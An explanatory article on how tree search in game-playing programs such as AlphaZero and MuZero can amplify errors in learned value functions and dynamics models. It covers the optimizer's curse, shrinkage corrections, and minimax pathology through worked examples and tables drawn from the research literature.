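# How tree search amplifies errors in learned value functions and dynamics models

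## How a program plans with a learned evaluator

Tree search is a family of methods that computer programs use to choose actions. The program examines possible sequences of actions from the current situation, scores the situation at the end of each sequence, and picks the next action that leads to the best scores. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s, and so did AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In AlphaGo's successors, a neural network that learned from play provides the scores, and in some of these programs a network also predicts the result of each action.

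A learned evaluator network sometimes gives a bad situation a high score. A search compares thousands of scored futures and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can select a bad situation as easily as a good one with the same score. A longer search scores more futures and can therefore find more of these mistakes. Whether it does, and how much harm results, depends on the design of the search and on what the network gets wrong.

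### States, values and leaves

In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2020) describes the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, the reward for that transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In chess, a state is a position, an action is a move, and the only reward comes at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. In a video game, the player scores points throughout, and the discount factor makes later points count for less than early ones. At γ = 0.997, which several programs have used for Atari games, a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.74 and a point 1,000 steps away for about 0.05. Chess and Go programs set γ to 1 because a win on move 90 is worth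 as much as a win on move 30.

The value of a state is the discounted total of the rewards that a player can expect from there on:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The expectation depends on how play continues, so in a two-player game the value of most interest is the one under best play by both sides. Nobody knows these true values for a large game, so programs estimate them, and "value function" here means the estimate. An "evaluator" is whatever scores the states that a search reaches, usually a value function.

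A game tree has the current state at its root and a branch for each possible action, then a branch for each action after that, until the game ends. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can follow every line to the end. Chess has around $10^{47}$ positions, and Plaat calculates that a computer spending one nanosecond on each would need about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. Go has around $10^{170}$ positions, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives roughly 250 available moves per turn. With 35 moves available at each turn, as in a typical chess middlegame, there are 1,225 ways to play the next two plies (a ply is one move by one player) and about 1.5 million ways to play the next four. In games like chess and Go, the program therefore has to stop searching before the end of the game. The states where it stops are the leaves of its search tree, and the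 evaluator scores them.

Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that with exact values, a single step of lookahead gives the best move, so a program with an exact evaluator would have little reason to search deeper. Deeper search is useful because the evaluator is sometimes wrong, but the same errors also make it risky.

### Minimax on a small tree

The oldest way to turn leaf scores into a decision is minimax. It assumes that the program will choose the move with the highest score for itself and that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest. Plaat works through a tree two plies deep, with three moves for the program and three replies to each:

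| Program's move | Leaf scores after the three replies | Score of the move (the minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Second | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Third | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The program takes the maximum of the last column and plays the second move, which guarantees a score of 2. The first move could lead to a 6, but the opponent would choose the reply worth 1. The rule for carrying scores from the leaves to the root is called the backup rule, and here it alternates between minimum and maximum.

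Suppose that the evaluator gets one of the nine leaves wrong, giving the first leaf of the third move a 5 when its true worth is 1. The minimum for that move rises from 1 to 5, so the program plays it, although it is worth only 1 against a good opponent. Whether an error changes the decision depends on where it falls and whether the backup rule passes it up the tree. An error of the same size elsewhere can have no effect. If the evaluator raises the 6 after the first move to 10, the opponent's best reply is still worth 1 and the program still plays the second move.

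In practice, minimax programs add alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the result. In the best case, it cuts the number of leaves evaluated to about the square root of the full number, so a program can search twice as deep in the same time. At a given depth, it returns the same value as plain minimax, including any error caused by the evaluator.

### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

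Plain minimax searches all moves equally. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree one simulation at a time and mostly searches moves that look good or that it has hardly tried. Early versions scored a new leaf by playing random moves to the end of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which scores leaves with a neural network instead. For any position, the network outputs a value $v$, which estimates the outcome, and a policy prior, which gives each legal move a probability as a first guess at which moves are worth searching.

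The search stores three numbers for each move $a$ from each state $s$ in its tree. The visit count $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through that move, $Q(s,a)$ is the average leaf value from those simulations, and $P(s,a)$ is the prior. Each simulation has four steps.

The first is selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the move with the highest total of value and exploration bonus, which Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, write in a form equivalent to

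$$\text{total} = Q(s,a) + \text{bonus}, \qquad \text{bonus} = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N(s)}\;P(s,a)}{N(s,a) + 1}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state and $c$ is a constant that sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as visits pile up. Take a root with 16 visits so far, $c = 1.25$, values on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win), and three moves:

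| Move | Visits N | Average value Q | Prior P | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| B | 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The search selects B. It applies the same formula in the state after B, now from the opponent's point of view, and continues down until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. In the second step, expansion, it adds that state as a new leaf. In the third step, evaluation, the search runs the network once on the leaf to get a value and a set of priors. Suppose the value is 0.85 for the player at the root. In the last step, backup, the search includes this value in the running average of every move on the path. The average for B becomes (5 × 0.55 + 0.85) / 6 = 0.60, and its visit count becomes 6.

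The next simulation goes to B again because its total, using the new average, is 0.82, against 0.78 for A. If the leaf's true value was only 0.25, an accurate network would have lowered B's average to 0.50 and its total to 0.72, and the next simulation would have gone to A. An error at a leaf therefore affects both a move's score and where the search looks afterwards. Further visits to B can expose the error or reach more leaves that the network overrates in the same way.

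When the simulations run out, the program plays the root move with the most visits. It could play the move with the highest average value, but, as Plaat notes, that average may rest on very few simulations. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. It trained its network on games against itself, moving the value toward the final result of the game and the prior toward the share of visits each move received in the search.

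### What AlphaZero knows and what MuZero has to learn

AlphaZero runs its simulations with the exact rules of the game, which determine the position after each move, the legal moves and whether the game is over. When a simulation reaches a finished game, the program uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that plans without being given the rules. It learns three functions. The first turns observations, such as a board or recent screen images, into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. The second is the dynamics model, which takes an internal state and an action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and gives a prior and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. In training,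 the program runs the model forward five steps along actions that were actually taken and corrects the predicted rewards, values and priors. The internal state does not have to correspond to the real one, as long as those three predictions are accurate.

Inside its tree MuZero has no rules to fall back on. It checks which moves are legal only at the root, and it can search past the end of a game, where the network has to keep predicting the final result. The number that it backs up from a leaf also has more parts. For a leaf $n$ steps below a state, it is the predicted rewards along the way plus the predicted value at the end:

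$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n v$$

Error can enter these searches in four places.

| Quantity | AlphaZero | MuZero | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf value | learned | learned | shifts the average of every move on the path |
| Transition | exact | learned | the evaluator scores a state that the action would not produce |
| Reward | exact | learned | the plan collects points that do not exist |
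| Policy prior | learned | learned | simulations go to the wrong moves |

An error in the prior differs from the other three because the prior is never averaged into $Q$. It can cause the search to visit a good move too rarely, which may decide the choice of move in a short search, but its influence fades as visits grow. Although one network produces both the prior and the value, one can be wrong where the other is right. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared an AlphaZero network's values with the true values across all the legal states of a game and found them inaccurate. It also shows a position in which the prior favors a winning move while the value predicts a loss.

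### Five conditions under which more search hurts

An imperfect evaluator does not by itself make search harmful. The argument that it does needs five premises. More search makes decisions worse if

- (A) the evaluator errs,
- (B) some poor options score above good ones,
- (C) more search brings more such options within reach,
- (D) the backup rule carries their inflated scores to the decision, and
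- (E) nothing corrects them first.

Condition A is true of every learned evaluator for a large game, but it does no damage alone. Condition B concerns rankings, because a network that overrated every position by exactly 0.1 would leave every ranking, and so every decision, unchanged. Condition C concerns the growth of the tree. In the chess example, going from two plies to four multiplies the number of leaves by more than a thousand, but the extra leaves add to the danger only if some are overrated and the search reaches those. In the minimax tree above, condition D holds for one error and fails for another, and a backup rule that averages will pass on different errors from one that maximizes. Condition E fails, to the program's benefit, whenever the search looks beyond an overrated leaf and finds the refutation, or reaches a finished game that the rules can score.

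The five conditions describe how extra search can do harm, but they don't determine how much. Extra search also finds real threats and opportunities, so a program plays worse overall only when the harm exceeds that gain.

### Why most people expect the opposite

Search has made programs stronger in nearly every well-known game, often much stronger. Playing strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much as that opponent. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) reports that in the experiments on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the program was about 2,000 Elo points stronger with search than when the same network chose moves directly from its prior.

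The gain also grows with the size of the search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) measured the strength of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type. Without search, its latest network was rated about 2738, the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move raised the rating to about 3063, and 512 raised it to about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human. Strength rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of simulations, for both weak and strong networks. The ratings with search are extrapolated from games that KataGo's networks played among themselves, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the upward trend is hardly in doubt.

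Muppidi and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which copies of one planner played each other on a small Go board, each with a different number of simulations per move. With 16 simulations, the planner averaged a score of 0.314 against the other budgets. The average rose to 0.506 with 32 simulations, 0.704 with 64, and 0.782 with 96. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) reports that in the board game Hex, four search methods run for 800 iterations per move all clearly beat the network on its own. AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and Silver and colleagues found that extra thinking time helped AlphaZero more than it helped Stockfish.

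Searching deeper helps because an evaluator scores a position as it stands and easily misses a capture two moves away, while a search with exact rules plays out the capture and scores the resulting position. Plaat treats the benefit of depth as a basic assumption of the field and remarks that deeper search does not often make decisions worse in practice.

However, these results are averages over many games, mostly between programs of similar design. More search can raise the win rate even if it leads to worse moves in some positions, as long as it leads to better moves in more of them. Schmid observes that the top programs in chess, Go and shogi all search, but adds that a larger tree is not guaranteed to give a better move when the values are approximate.

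## Why the option with the highest score is usually overrated

Picking the highest of many imperfect scores is risky even without a tree, and the risk is easier to see that way. Suppose that a program has a list of options, each with a score, and takes the one with the highest. Write each score as

$$S_i = T_i + e_i$$

where $T_i$ is the true value of option $i$ and $e_i$ is the evaluator's error. Suppose also that the evaluator is unbiased, so that for any option named in advance the error averages zero. Nobody names the top-scoring option in advance. It came out on top partly because of its true value and partly because of its error, so its error tends to be positive.

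Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of each project and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the projects the executive picks will on average turn out worse than estimated. The winner's curse is a similar effect in auctions. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

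The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019) gives it in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let $i$ be the chosen option and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then $S_i \geq S_b$, because $i$ has the highest score, and $T_i \leq T_b$, because $b$ is the best. Therefore

$$e_i = S_i - T_i \;\geq\; S_b - T_b = e_b$$

Which option is truly best does not depend on the errors, so $e_b$ averages zero, and $e_i$ therefore averages zero or more. This holds for error distributions of any shape, even if the errors are correlated.

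### An inflated estimate and a worse decision

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reprints, has three options that are all worth 0. Each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85. With four options it averages 1.03, and with ten it averages 1.54. Whoever picks the top option will be disappointed but has lost nothing, since the other options were also worth 0. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, also stresses that the "curse" is an over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision.

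Smith and Winkler then moved the three true values apart, to $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. A simulation mistake made the overestimates in their 2006 paper too small, so the figures here come from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

| Gap Δ | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
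| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The size of the overestimate does not reliably indicate how much value is lost to wrong choices. The overestimate is largest at a gap of 0, where a wrong choice loses nothing. At a gap of 1 it is smaller, but 27% of choices lose some value.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the distinction exact for companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one that does best. They use the term regret for the true value lost by not choosing the best option, and they link it to two kinds of overestimate:

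$$(S_i - T_i) - (S_i - T_b) = T_b - T_i$$

The first bracket compares the winner's score with its true value, and the second compares that score with the true value of the best option. The score cancels, leaving the regret on the right, which depends only on which option the company picked. A correction that makes the winning score more accurate without changing the winner therefore does not reduce regret. In simulated tests of two versions with equal noise, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected averages worked best for choosing which version to adopt. For small and moderate differences, other methods gave a less biased estimate of the winner's true value.

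### The best of ten, a hundred and a thousand

In most real choices, the options differ in value. Suppose each score is the sum of a true value and an error, which are independent and both standard normal. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.539, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, so the highest of ten scores averages √2 × 1.539, or about 2.18. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is error, and the highest score overestimates its option's value by about 1.09. Arbuzov derives a general formula for the overestimate, which gives the same answer here.

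| Options | Average score of the choice | Its average true value | Average true value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With a thousand options, the program overestimates its choice by 2.29, about twice as much as with ten, but the choice is also worth about twice as much. Conditions A to C all hold: the evaluator makes errors, some poor options outscore good ones, and a longer list contains more such options. The longer list also contains more good options, however, and the gain from these outweighs the harm.

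Regret also grows, from 0.45 to 0.95, because the best option in the longer list is better than the best option in the shorter one. Rising regret therefore doesn't show lookahead pathology, in which more search gives worse decisions. Pathology occurs when the choice from the longer list is worth less than the choice from the shorter one, which never happens in this example.

Adding more options has diminishing returns. Going from ten options to a hundred adds 0.69 to the true value of the choice, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds 0.52. These figures assume normally distributed errors. If very large errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, choosing from a longer list can give a worse result than choosing from a shorter one, which matters for the comparison with optimizing a proxy objective.

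### One good option among many poor ones

Now suppose that one option is familiar, is worth 1, and is scored exactly by the evaluator. The program also has $n$ unfamiliar options, all worth 0, whose scores have independent standard normal errors. It picks the familiar option only if every unfamiliar one scores below 1. Each does so with probability 0.841, so the program picks the familiar option with probability $0.841^n$. The expected true value of its choice is also $0.841^n$, since the other options are worth 0.

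| Unfamiliar options | Average score of the choice | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0.18 |

Here a longer list of options raises the highest score but makes the decision worse. At $n = 10$ the program overestimates the value of its choice by 1.41 on average, and its regret is 0.82. Without the unfamiliar options, it would have obtained the full value of 1.

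The expected value of the choice falls as options are added mainly because every added option is a poor one and the program doesn't adjust their scores for error. The good option's exact score, which gives it no chance of a lucky error, is only a small part of the cause. If that score has the same standard normal error as the rest, the expected value still falls from 0.76 with one poor option to 0.45 with five and 0.32 with ten.

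All the unfamiliar options in the example are worthless, which is a deliberately harsh assumption. If their true values are standard normal too, the chosen option's true value averages 0.98 with one unfamiliar option, slightly less than the familiar option alone, but 1.13 with ten. So equal errors inflate the score without making the choice worse as long as the extra options are as good, on average, as the ones already on the list, but even equal errors can also make the choice worse when the extra options are mostly bad.

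### Errors that differ between options

Unequal errors can lead to a worse choice even when the true values of all options come from the same distribution. If a program chooses among ten options with standard normal true values and exact scores, it always picks the best one, which is worth 1.54 on average. If ten more options from the same distribution are added, but their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 4, the top score nearly always belongs to one of the added options, and the program's choice is worth only about 0.4 on average. The added options are no worse on average than the original ten, but large positive errors often lift their scores above the exact ones.

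Arbuzov works out the equivalent for auctions. If ten bidders estimate the value of the same item and one is exactly right, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, which happens once in 512 auctions. If the bidders' errors range in size from 0.2 to 1.1, the most precise bidder wins 0.85% of the time and the least precise 20.5%. School rankings have the same problem, because luck affects a small school's average score more. Six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times their share.

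The highest score is less inflated when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the program picks an overestimated option. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen estimate is right on average. Positions a move or two apart on a game board share most of their pieces, and probably much of the evaluator's error as well. Treating their errors as independent would then overstate the optimizer's curse.

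Errors can also depend on the true value. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, give a formula for this when both are normal. Let $r$ be the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. The correlation between score and true value is then

$$q = \frac{1 + \rho r}{\sqrt{1 + 2\rho r + r^2}}$$

With standard normal true values, the top-scoring option is worth, on average, $q$ times the expected maximum, so a longer list helps if $q$ is positive and hurts if it is negative. If the evaluator tends to overrate good options, $\rho$ is positive and a longer list still helps, however inflated the winning score. $q$ is negative when $\rho$ is below $-1/r$, which requires an evaluator that overrates bad options and underrates good ones, with errors that vary more than the true values do. With $r = 2$ and $\rho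 = -0.8$, for example, $q$ is −0.45. The highest of ten scores then averages 2.06, but the true value of that option averages −0.69. With a thousand options, the average score rises to 4.35 and the average true value falls to −1.45, so lengthening the list makes the choice worse.

Such a complete reversal is extreme, and an evaluator that ranked options backwards everywhere would be useless at any search depth. A reversal in one part of the game is easier to imagine. Longer lists can make the selection worse, but Lu and Smits also prove that if the selector takes a fixed share of the options, scaling down all the errors never lowers the average true value of those it takes, whatever the correlation.

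### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about the true value and combine it, by Bayes' rule, with a prior, which is a belief about what such options are usually worth. If everything is normal and the options have an average true value of $\mu$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{T}_i = \mu + \lambda_i (S_i - \mu), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

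where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_i$ that of the errors for option $i$. This is called shrinkage because it pulls every score toward the average, and the noisiest scores furthest. An unbiased score is right on average for a given true value. The program is in the opposite position: it knows the score and wants the true value, so it needs an estimate that is right on average for a given score. The corrected estimate is, and picking the highest one therefore brings no disappointment on average.

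In the example with ten, a hundred and a thousand options, $\lambda$ is ½ for every option. Shrinkage therefore halves every score, which removes the inflation but doesn't change the order of the options or the choice. Shrinkage can improve the choice when options differ in how noisy their scores are or in what they are usually worth. Suppose one familiar option is worth 1 and the true values of the unfamiliar options vary. With shrinkage, an unfamiliar option must score above 2 to be chosen. This raises the expected value of the choice from 0.98 to 1.03 with one unfamiliar option, and from 1.13 to 1.21 with ten.

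*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) recommends this method, and a reader's comment on it gives a good test case. One box is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50 gold coins. Nine others hold 45 each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. These labels ranged from 36 to 60, so a naive chooser takes the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins. The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. The remaining share gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.07, which shrinks the 60 to 49.4, just below the exact 50. The chooser now picks the right box without knowing beforehand what such boxes usually hold.

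Correcting for this overrating requires knowing the probability distributions involved, and Ben-Haim asks where those would come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. When the noise differs between options, *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) shows that even the correct ranking depends on the size of each option's error as well as its score. An AlphaZero network gives a single value for each position, with no estimate of its error.

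Training a value network to predict results already shrinks its estimates somewhat, because it pushes the output toward the average result of positions the network represents similarly, much as a Bayesian estimate would. This holds only for the kinds of positions the network was trained on, and a search can reach others. It also requires the training targets to be real results, because targets that are themselves maxima of estimates reintroduce the overestimation.

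*Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) measured score inflation and decision quality separately, for a program that picks teams of characters in the video game *Heroes of the Storm*. The program's value function predicts each team's chance of winning. For the tenth of human teams predicted to benefit most from combining their characters, real win rates were about 1.4 percentage points below the prediction. The researchers also built simulated versions of the game in which they knew every team's true chance of winning. Giving the search those true values raised its win rate by 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.6. But when they retrained the value function inside a simulated game, the search did not overestimate its own teams. Its predictions averaged 0.6 points below the truth, with an interval from −1.8 to +0.2. The errors led the search to worse picks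 without inflating its predictions, so a check for inflated scores alone would have missed the problem.

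## When deeper minimax search makes worse moves

At the root of a game tree, a program compares scores that are maxima and minima of other scores, and each extra ply adds another round of selection. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found games in which deeper search gives worse moves, an effect now called minimax pathology.

In a position where some moves keep a forced win (one that the opponent cannot prevent) and others give it away, a correct decision is a move that keeps the win. Minimax is pathological for a given game and evaluator if correct decisions become less frequent as the search gets deeper. This definition excludes searches that reach the end of the game, because exact results then guarantee a correct decision.

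It is tempting to think that minimax makes errors bigger on the way up the tree, but it cannot. If every leaf score is within 0.2 of its true value, the root score is also within 0.2 of its true value, however deep the search. Changing each number in a list by at most 0.2 changes the maximum of the list by at most 0.2:

$$\left|\max_i S_i - \max_i T_i\right| \;\leq\; \max_i \left|S_i - T_i\right|$$

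The same holds for the minimum, and so for every level of the tree. But the probability of mistaking a lost position for a won one can grow with depth. If win and loss are the only possible scores, every mistake is already as large as it can be, so the bound doesn't rule any out.

### A model with only wins and losses

Beal's 1980 model uses a very simple game tree. Every position is won or lost for the player to move and offers the same number of moves. The evaluator misclassifies each leaf with the same small probability, independently of the other leaves.

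Suppose each position has two moves and the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. From a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A one-ply search labels the position lost only if the evaluator is right about both, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The search therefore misclassifies a lost position as won 19% of the time, compared with 10% for the evaluator applied directly.

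The extra ply reduces error in won positions. If only one of the two moves wins, the search misjudges the position only when the evaluator gets the winning move wrong and the losing move right, which happens 9% of the time. If both moves win, the probability is 1%. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) point out in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that a ply of search adds error only in lost positions. They also argue that every interesting game contains lost positions, since otherwise one player could never lose.

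The overall effect depends on how common each case is. Beal keeps the proportion of lost positions the same at every level, which for two moves requires it to be 38.2%. Just over three quarters of the won positions then have a single winning move. Let $p$ be the probability that the search judges a lost position won, and $q$ the probability that it judges a won position lost. One more ply changes them to

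$$p' = 1 - (1-q)^2, \qquad q' = 0.764\,p\,(1-q) + 0.236\,p^2$$

Repeating this from 10% gives the following error rates.

| Plies searched | Lost positions judged won | Won positions judged lost | All positions misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 18.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 27.5% | 25.4% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 36.6% | 32.2% |

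Deeper search also makes decisions worse. When a program must choose between a winning move and a losing one, it picks the winning move 90% of the time if it applies the evaluator directly to the two resulting positions, but only 69% of the time if it first searches eight plies below each position.

Errors grow faster when there are more moves per position. In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) calculated that each ply multiplies a small error rate by 1.24 with two moves per position, by 1.97 with ten and by 2.82 with forty. At forty moves, roughly the number in a chess middlegame, two plies would make mistakes about eight times as common. Errors in chess programs do not grow this way, and Beal concluded that the model was missing some essential property of real games.

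### Nau's theorem

Nau, in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved in 1980 that decisions can decline all the way to chance. The theorem concerns very regular trees. Every position has $m + n$ moves, and wherever the choice matters, $m$ of the moves are right and $n$ are wrong. The evaluator gives whole-number scores from 0 to some maximum, and its errors are independent and follow the same distribution at every leaf. Let $D(d)$ be the probability of a correct decision after a search to depth $d$. For almost every error distribution, and for all but finitely many values of $m$ and $n$,

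$$\lim_{d \to \infty} D(d) = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

As search deepens on these trees, a program's chance of choosing a right move approaches that of choosing at random. Nau plotted this chance for five evaluators in the case of one right and one wrong move, and all five curves approached 50%. The result also holds for finite games cut from these trees, as long as the search stops before the end of the game.

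As the search deepens, the maxima and minima gradually erase the difference between good and bad moves. This makes it more likely that all the moves at the root tie, and the program then has no information about which one to play. The problem differs from the optimizer's curse, in which the winning score is inflated.

### Pearl's board-splitting game

Nau's trees are abstract, and no real evaluator makes fully independent errors. Judea Pearl had devised a simple game to measure the efficiency of search procedures, and it allowed a more natural test.

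The game starts with a grid in which each square contains a 1 with probability 0.382 and a 0 otherwise. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player cuts what remains horizontally and discards one half, and they continue until one square is left. If it contains a 1, whoever moved last wins. The probability of 0.382 keeps long games balanced, because with any other value one player would almost always have a forced win from the start.

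An obvious evaluator counts the 1s left on the board, since the more 1s remain, the more likely the last player has a forced win. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) calculated how often minimax with this evaluator picks the winning move when one move wins and the other loses.

Nau then changed only the way the board is filled. In the new version, each branch of the game tree gets a random +1 or −1, and a square contains a 1 if the numbers on the path leading to it have a positive sum. Positions close together in the tree share most of their path, so they tend to be good or bad together. The table gives the share of correct decisions in both versions.

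| Search depth | Pearl's game, 7 moves left | Pearl's game, 10 moves left | Pearl's game, 14 moves left | Dependent version, 14 moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 67.5% | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 77.3% | 66.3% | 58.6% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 65.8% | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 7 | 100% | 65.6% | 56.7% | 95.4% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 55.2% | 97.9% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 50.1% | 98.1% |
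| 13 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, deeper search slightly improves the program's decisions when seven moves are left, but makes them steadily worse when fourteen are left. At depth 12 in the fourteen-move case, its choices are about as good as random ones. At depth 13 it plays perfectly because the search reaches the end of the game. The longest games that Nau could analyze had fifteen moves left, and in those the share of correct decisions falls from 58.8% at depth 1 to 50.1% at depth 13.

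Deeper search makes worse decisions even though its leaf scores are more accurate. Used without further search, the evaluator picks the winning move 58.8% of the time with fifteen moves left and 94.7% of the time with three left. Some readers of Nau's earlier work had suggested that chess avoids pathology because its evaluators improve toward the end of the game. Pearl's game shows that such improvement is not always enough, and the chess programmers Nau consulted did not think their evaluators improved this way.

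In the dependent version, Nau found no pathology at any game length from three to fourteen moves. Both versions have the same rules, evaluator and backup rule, so the difference must come from how good and bad positions are arranged in the tree.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, repeated the comparison with boards that players cut into more than two pieces. With seven moves left and two pieces per cut, searching to depth 5 instead of depth 1 raised the share of correct decisions in Pearl's game from 76% to 81%. With five pieces per cut, the same increase in depth lowered the share from 59% to 54%. In the dependent version with five pieces per cut, the share rose from 97% to almost 100%.

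### Why chess escapes

Nau's own explanation is that a chess move changes the board only slightly, so a strong position mostly leads to other strong positions. Beal came to the same conclusion by adding clusters to the win/loss model, so that in some fraction of positions, every move leads to a position with the same true value. A won position then often has many winning moves, and the search misjudges it only if the evaluator gets every one of them wrong. Beal found that with 16 moves per position, search reduces errors once the clustered fraction exceeds about 0.3.

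Beal then measured clustering in a real endgame, king and pawn against king, for which complete results were available. With the pawn on the edge of the board, all available moves led to the same result in 17,773 of 20,643 positions, or 86%. In a random arrangement, this would have been true of about a quarter of positions. Beal put the clustered fraction between 0.7 and 0.8, depending on the pawn's file, far more than the model requires.

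According to *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009), Pearl agreed that enough similarity removes pathology but thought that real games have too little of it. He proposed early endings as an alternative explanation. A chess game can end in checkmate at almost any point, so a search reaches some finished games long before its depth limit, and their results are exact. According to Nau's 1983 paper, Pearl showed that for one class of games and a wide range of evaluators, the evaluator's error would have to fall by more than 50% with each additional ply to prevent pathology. When Pearl placed endings at random throughout the same trees, the pathology disappeared.

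The threshold depends on the number of moves per position, so 50% does not apply to every game. In Beal's model without clusters, the error rate must fall by about 19% per ply with two moves per position, 49% with ten and 65% with forty just to cancel the growth caused by minimax. Few evaluators improve that fast from one ply to the next. Early endings make this improvement unnecessary because they break condition E, replacing the estimate with an exact result before the error can reach the root.

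In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek argues that the paradox came from measuring error in wins and losses instead of real-valued scores. Luštrek rebuilt Beal's model with real-valued positions and gave the evaluator normally distributed noise of the same size at every depth. If the root position is evenly balanced, positions a few moves away are still close to balanced, and a little noise can make a slightly lost position look won. Further down, many positions are clearly won or lost, so the same noise rarely changes which side appears to be winning. The rate of win/loss mistakes at the leaves therefore falls with depth. In Luštrek's model, it falls fast enough to outweigh the growth in error that Beal found, even without similarity between neighboring positions or early endings.

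Luštrek also explains how minimax can reduce noise. Suppose a player chooses between two moves and the evaluator underrates the better one. The other move's score may partly compensate, because the maximum cannot fall below either score. This makes the parent's score less variable than its children's scores. Taking the maximum still biases scores upward (the optimizer's curse), but taking the minimum at the opponent's next turn biases them downward. A bias shared by all the moves also does not affect the choice between them. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study of the king and rook against king chess endgame in which deeper search made backed-up scores less accurate but improved decisions.

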